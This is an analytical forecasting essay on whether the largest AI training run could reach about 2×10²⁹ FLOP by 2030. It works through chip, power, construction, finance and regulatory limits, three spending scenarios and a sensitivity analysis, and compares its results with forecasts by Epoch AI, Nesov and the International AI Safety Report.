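Adding up each year's chip production gives the world's stock of chips. Applying the shares for the developer, research and the final run gives the part used for one model. One H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation performs about 2.5×10²² FLOP in a year.

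### Setting the ceilings

The calculation starts from 2026, when chip sales should reach about 32.5 million H100-equivalents, which need about 25 gigawatts. Assume that chips then improve by 40% a year, both per dollar and per watt. If hyperscalers' spending kept growing 70% a year, the ceilings on new capacity would be as follows, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Ceiling | Assumption | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
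|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Output doubles every year | 65 | 130 | 260 | 520 |
| Power | 50 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year | 91 | 127 | 178 | 250 |
| Construction | 2.2× a year, like the largest single site on current plans | 72 | 157 | 346 | 761 |
| Finance | Spending grows 70% a year | 77 | 184 | 438 | 1,043 |
| Lowest | | 65 | 127 | 178 | 250 |

Chips are the tightest limit in 2027 and power becomes the tightest in 2028, though the two are almost equal that year. By 2030 the companies could pay for four times as much capacity as suppliers could deliver. The extra money would push up prices or stay unspent, but investors would probably stop funding 70% growth long before then.

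The power ceiling is the roughest of the four. If 72% of new capacity goes to the United States, as in the past, builders there would have to connect 36 gigawatts a year, about two-thirds of the large generation and storage that companies added in the country in 2025. Reaching the chip ceiling would also be hard, because doubling output every year to 2030 would take about half of the world's EUV machines.

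Taking the minimum for each year separately is slightly too strict, because power left over in 2027 can serve chips that arrive in 2028, and chips without a building can wait in storage. Carrying the spare power forward would raise the 2028 figure only from 127 million to 130 million, at which point the supply of chips becomes the limit.

### Why the limits are not independent

Suppose each of the four limits has an 80% chance of leaving enough room for the target run. The chance that all four do is 41% if the limits are independent, but 80% if the same conditions loosen or tighten them all together.

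Epoch AI allowed for such links in its 2024 study. It gave growth in chip production and growth in data centre power a correlation of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, because a company that invests heavily in chips will also invest in power. It gave the length of training runs and growth in power the same correlation, but its stated reason, that developers would train for longer when power is short, implies a negative correlation. Using a positive one makes the range of results too wide, because plentiful power then tends to coincide with long runs.

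A shortage of one input can reduce the need for another. In 2027 the spending in the table could pay for 77 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 43 gigawatts. Chip makers can supply only 65 million, which would need about 36 gigawatts. A forecaster who subtracts the chip and power shortfalls separately from the same total therefore counts part of the loss twice.

A fall in AI revenue would slow growth while easing every physical limit. If spending halved in 2028, buyers would want about a third of the chips that factories could make and a third of the power that builders could connect. Prices would then drop. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* expects shrinking Nvidia profit margins to make data centres that use its chips 30–60% cheaper. If prices fell by 30%, half the budget would still buy 71% as much equipment as the full budget did before.

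### Three spending scenarios

The scenarios below differ only in spending and use the same physical limits and shares. They assume that chips start running half a year after sale, to allow for installation and construction delays, and that none are retired before 2030.

| | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending levels off after 2027 | Spending falls after 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex in 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
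| In 2028 | $2.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $0.55 trillion |
| In 2030 | $6.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $0.55 trillion |
| Computing per dollar and per watt | +40% a year | +40% a year | +40% a year |
| Chip ceiling | doubles yearly | doubles yearly | doubles yearly |
| Power ceiling | 50 GW a year | 50 GW a year | 50 GW a year |
| Construction ceiling | 2.2× a year | 2.2× a year | 2.2× a year |
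| New capacity, 2027 to 2030 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 65, 127, 178, 250 | 64, 90, 126, 177 | 64, 45, 63, 88 |
| Binding constraint | chips, then power | finance | finance |
| World total sold by end of 2030 | 670 million | 510 million | 310 million |
| Running in mid-2030 | 420 million | 330 million | 230 million |
| Largest developer's share | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Research's share of that | 40% | 40% | 40% |
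| Final run's share of research | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Arithmetic and utilisation | 8-bit, 40% | 8-bit, 40% | 8-bit, 40% |
| Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | 1.3×10²⁹ | 1.0×10²⁹ | 7×10²⁸ |
| Compared with 2×10²⁹ | 64% | 50% | 34% |

Spending in 2030 differs twelvefold between the scenarios in the first and last columns, but the size of the largest training run differs less than twofold. In the first scenario, companies waste much of the extra money because of physical limits. In the last scenario, companies still have everything they bought up to 2027, and half a trillion dollars a year buys more computing each year as chips improve.

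The world's total stock of chips also keeps growing when spending is flat, by 61% in 2029 and 53% in 2030 in the middle scenario.

The final run falls short of the target in all three scenarios, even though each scenario has enough chips to reach it. Based on the shares in the table, the final run uses 1.2% of the world's computing for a year, or 2.9% for 150 days. Reaching the target in the middle scenario would take 2.4% for a year. The three results imply that training compute grows 2.7- to 3-fold a year from Grok 4 onward, compared with fivefold in the past.

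Retiring older chips would lower the chip count most in the last scenario. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its own count because older chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock, but they make up a larger share when sales stop growing. Chips sold by the end of 2026 make up 12% of those running in mid-2030 in the first scenario and 23% in the last.

### Which assumption moves the answer most

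The next table changes one assumption at a time in the middle scenario.

| Assumption | Range | Largest run (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run's share of research | 10–30% | 7×10²⁸ to 2×10²⁹ | 3.0 |
| Largest developer's share of the world's compute | 10–25% | 5×10²⁸ to 1.3×10²⁹ | 2.5 |
| Research's share | 25–50% | 6×10²⁸ to 1.3×10²⁹ | 2.0 |
| Hyperscaler spending | falls, or grows 70% a year | 7×10²⁸ to 1.3×10²⁹ | 1.9 |
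| Utilisation | 25–40% | 6×10²⁸ to 1.0×10²⁹ | 1.6 |
| New power for AI | 21–50 GW a year | 7×10²⁸ to 1.0×10²⁹ | 1.5 |
| Growth in computing per dollar | 30–45% a year | 9×10²⁸ to 1.1×10²⁹ | 1.2 |

The final run's share matters most, and it depends more on a manager's decision than on any supplier. Denain and Wu measured shares from 10% to 23%, so 30% would be a departure from past behaviour. A developer would go that high if it expected one very large model to be worth more than the experiments it displaced. The utilisation range also draws partly on Denain and Wu's assumptions of 15–35% for pretraining on the restricted chips that Chinese companies use, and less for reinforcement learning.

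The low end for power assumes that American AI demand reaches only 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Builders worldwide could then connect about 21 gigawatts a year, which is less than the 2026 chips need, and power would limit the middle scenario as much as halving spending would. This looks too pessimistic given the sites already under construction, but power could still limit scaling even though one training run needs so little of it.

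If all three shares are at their low ends and spending falls, the largest run is about 1.4×10²⁸ FLOP. If all three are at their high ends and spending grows 70% a year, it is 4×10²⁹ FLOP. The target lies well inside this range, in its upper half. Both cases are extreme combinations, and a simulation with linked inputs would give a narrower likely range.

### Why published forecasts disagree

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI in 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest at the time of writing. Measured from Grok 4, that is 5×10²⁹ FLOP, five times the middle scenario. Epoch AI expected the world's installed computing capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. It estimated that a frontier run occupied about 2.5% of that capacity while it was under way. If runs grow 1,000-fold and the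 stock grows 64-fold, one run would occupy 39% of the stock by 2030:

2.5% × 1,000 ÷ 64 = 39%

Training for three times as long would cut the required share of the world's chips to 13%. The scenarios put that share at about 3%, which explains most of the gap between them and Epoch AI's trend. To follow the trend, one developer would have to obtain a large part of the world's chips and use most of them to train one model.

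*AI in 2030* supports its spending assumption with the leading developers' revenue, which had been tripling each year. On that trend, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. OpenAI tripled its annualised revenue in the year to August 2026, according to You and Bye, and Anthropic grew faster. But OpenAI's growth stalled in the autumn, which shows how quickly the trend can end for one company.

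The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that growth in compute, data and algorithms is "technically feasible" until around 2030. This is weaker than a forecast because it covers what suppliers could support and leaves open whether anyone will pay for it. The report puts the computing cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and of the next generation at $1–10 billion. It warns that if such investments fail to earn revenue, companies may cut them sharply, which would substantially slow the fivefold annual growth in compute. Among the gaps in the evidence, it lists whether energy, chip production and capital spending can keep pace.

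The same report presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. The OECD considers all four plausible but doesn't assign probabilities to them. A forecaster can use the scenarios to check for missing possibilities but has to estimate how likely each one is.

Nesov expects a long slowdown because spending on a single training system can't keep growing. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2022. OpenAI's Abilene site was due to have 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing speed. That means speed grew 3.55-fold a year, while the cost of such a system grew about 2.35-fold. On this trend, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will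 pay without a transformative commercial success. After that, computing speed would grow only as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase in speed of 2022–2028 would then take another 22 years.

The forecast for Abilene has held up, since Epoch AI put the site at 1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, which matches 400,000 Blackwells. Nesov projects a run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP for 2028, and two more years of 1.4-fold annual growth would bring it to the middle scenario's 1×10²⁹. The agreement is partly luck, because Nesov assumes one new machine training for three and a half months in 16-bit arithmetic, while the scenario assumes a share of all the world's chips running for a year.

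Nesov and *AI in 2030* are closer than their conclusions suggest. Epoch AI priced its 2030 training cluster at $200 billion. At Nesov's prices, that sum would buy a machine that could perform about 1.4×10²⁹ FLOP in three and a half months, or 7×10²⁹ in nine months of 8-bit training. Much of their disagreement about 2030 is therefore over how long the owner would dedicate the whole machine to one model. They disagree more about the 2030s, when Nesov expects spending to stop rising.

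Nesov's 1.4-fold rate may also be too low for a developer that can train across many sites, because older chips keep running alongside new ones. Another commenter multiplies 1.3-fold annual growth in chip production by 1.2-fold hardware gains and gets about 56% growth a year, close to the middle scenario's 53% in 2030.

### How the 2024 study has held up

Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study has until 2030 to succeed or fail, but several of its inputs can already be compared with the record.

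| Input | 2024 study | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known run, late 2026 | 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP at fourfold annual growth | 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
| TSMC packaging, end of 2026 | about 87,000 wafers a month on TSMC's announced plans | about 100,000 expected |
| Largest site | 1–5 gigawatts by 2030 | about 1 gigawatt in early 2026 |
| US power for AI | 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 30 by 2030 | about 22 needed for chips sold by the end of 2025 |
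| Share of chips in the largest run | 26% (range 16–40%) | about 2.5% in 2025 |
| First constraint | power | memory and packaging in 2026 |

The study's estimate of supply was too low. The 22-gigawatt figure is the American share of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate. It includes cooling and other overheads and counts chips that weren't yet running, so the comparison is rough. Still, the industry came close to the study's 2030 figure about five years early. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting, and those forecasts were far too low.

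The study's estimate of the share was too high. It used Google's chips to represent the best-supplied developer and assumed that 80% of a company's compute would go to training, because if training compute grows fourfold a year, serving last year's models takes only about a quarter as much compute as training this year's. But OpenAI gave about half of its compute to research in 2025, and final runs have taken only about a tenth of research spending. Using the study's 26% share in the first scenario, with a 150-day run, gives 1.1×10³⁰ FLOP, close to the study's own central estimate for chips. So its chip forecast still looks reasonable, and almost all of the difference from the scenarios comes from how developers divide their compute.

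Epoch AI also suggested that investors might pay for the larger runs if, for example, a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI's revenue tripled over roughly GPT-5's first year, and its products together probably earned more than $20 billion. The investment followed, but much of it went into serving customers and running experiments.

Simple trends have predicted spending well over short periods. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), hyperscalers' capex in mid-2026 was on track with Epoch's earlier projection, while Wall Street's estimates had repeatedly been too low. Large sites, however, opened about four months later than forecast. A forecaster can therefore extend the spending trend for a year or two and add a delay between the spending and the date the chips start running.

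### What a shortfall would do to model progress

Better algorithms could make up for part of a shortfall. Bengio and colleagues cite the same threefold yearly gain in efficiency as EPRI, but with a plausible range of two- to sixfold. At the threefold rate, a run with half the target's compute would match it after about eight months of algorithmic progress. The old fivefold trend leads to 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP in mid-2030, sixteen times the middle scenario, and closing that gap at the same threefold rate would take about two and a half years.

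These estimates assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when compute growth slows. Researchers find better algorithms partly by training many experimental models, so a compute shortage could slow that work. If the annual gain from algorithms fell from threefold to 1.7-fold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the eight-month delay would grow to about 15 months and the two-and-a-half-year delay to about five years.

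Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this argument into a forecast. They measured progress by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. The evaluation group METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The study's model has two parts:

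time horizon = a function of (training compute × algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency ∝ growth in compute for experiments

If training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, and both compute and time horizon have grown at constant rates, their growth rates must be proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of time horizon.

To test part of the model, the researchers compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available models. Models within each family were trained by nearly the same methods but with different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute along roughly straight lines of similar slope on a graph with logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for models trained on too much or too little data for their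 size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The researchers then applied OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

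The time horizon of OpenAI's models had grown at nearly the same rate as the company's research compute, so the forecast can use compute growth to estimate time-horizon growth. In the middle scenario, a developer with a fixed share of the world's chips would increase its compute about 1.6-fold in 2029. At that rate, time horizon would double every 18 months instead of every seven months.

The evidence for the model is thin. Data from two families of AI models show that compute helps when algorithms stay fixed, but they can't show that algorithmic progress depends on experiments, the assumption that makes the delays so long. The trend lines for these families also flatten slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. They estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about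 2-fold to 37-fold.

Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, because OpenAI's staff was growing much more slowly than its compute. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter far more, but the model assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development without extra compute. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. OpenAI researchers' rapidly growing use of coding agents makes the possibility of such a feedback loop harder to leave out.

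The timing of any slowdown is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust to slower compute growth within months. A commenter on Nesov's essay guesses that even if compute and hiring stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because companies would learn to use what they had more efficiently. If the commenter is right, a compute slowdown in 2029 wouldn't become obvious in the models until 2031 or 2032.

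More compute may also improve models without adding as much commercial value. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved about as much as expected from past scaling. If models from large training runs keep disappointing customers, developers may choose to stop well short of the target even if they have plenty of chips.

### Limits that money can't offset

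Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons compute might depart from its trend, and proposals for limits multiplied in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to block risky training, and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in November. Three major proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but none is law. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause all advanced AI development, Reason reported in November.

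These proposals would affect a forecast very differently. If a developer triples the size of its largest run every year, a mandatory wait that adds three months to each cycle would slow growth to about 2.4-fold a year. After four years, the largest run would be 34 times its original size instead of 81. A pause or a firm cap on training would stop the growth, however many chips the developer owned. The world's total capacity could keep growing under a cap because companies would still buy chips to serve customers, although some investors would lose interest if they no longer expected better models.

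A company can buy a generator to get around a slow utility, but it can't lawfully buy its way around a ban. Legal and agreed limits therefore belong on a separate branch of the forecast:

chance of reaching the target = chance of no binding limit × chance of reaching it without one

If the chance of a binding limit before 2030 is 20%, and the chance of reaching the target without one is 50%, the overall chance is 40%. More investment might raise the second figure to 70% and the overall chance to 56%, but no amount of investment could raise the overall chance above 80%. The 20% is illustrative, and a forecaster should revise it when a bill passes or when the leading developers sign an agreement that outsiders can verify. The forecaster should also check whether the bill or agreement restricts training or only the release of finished models.
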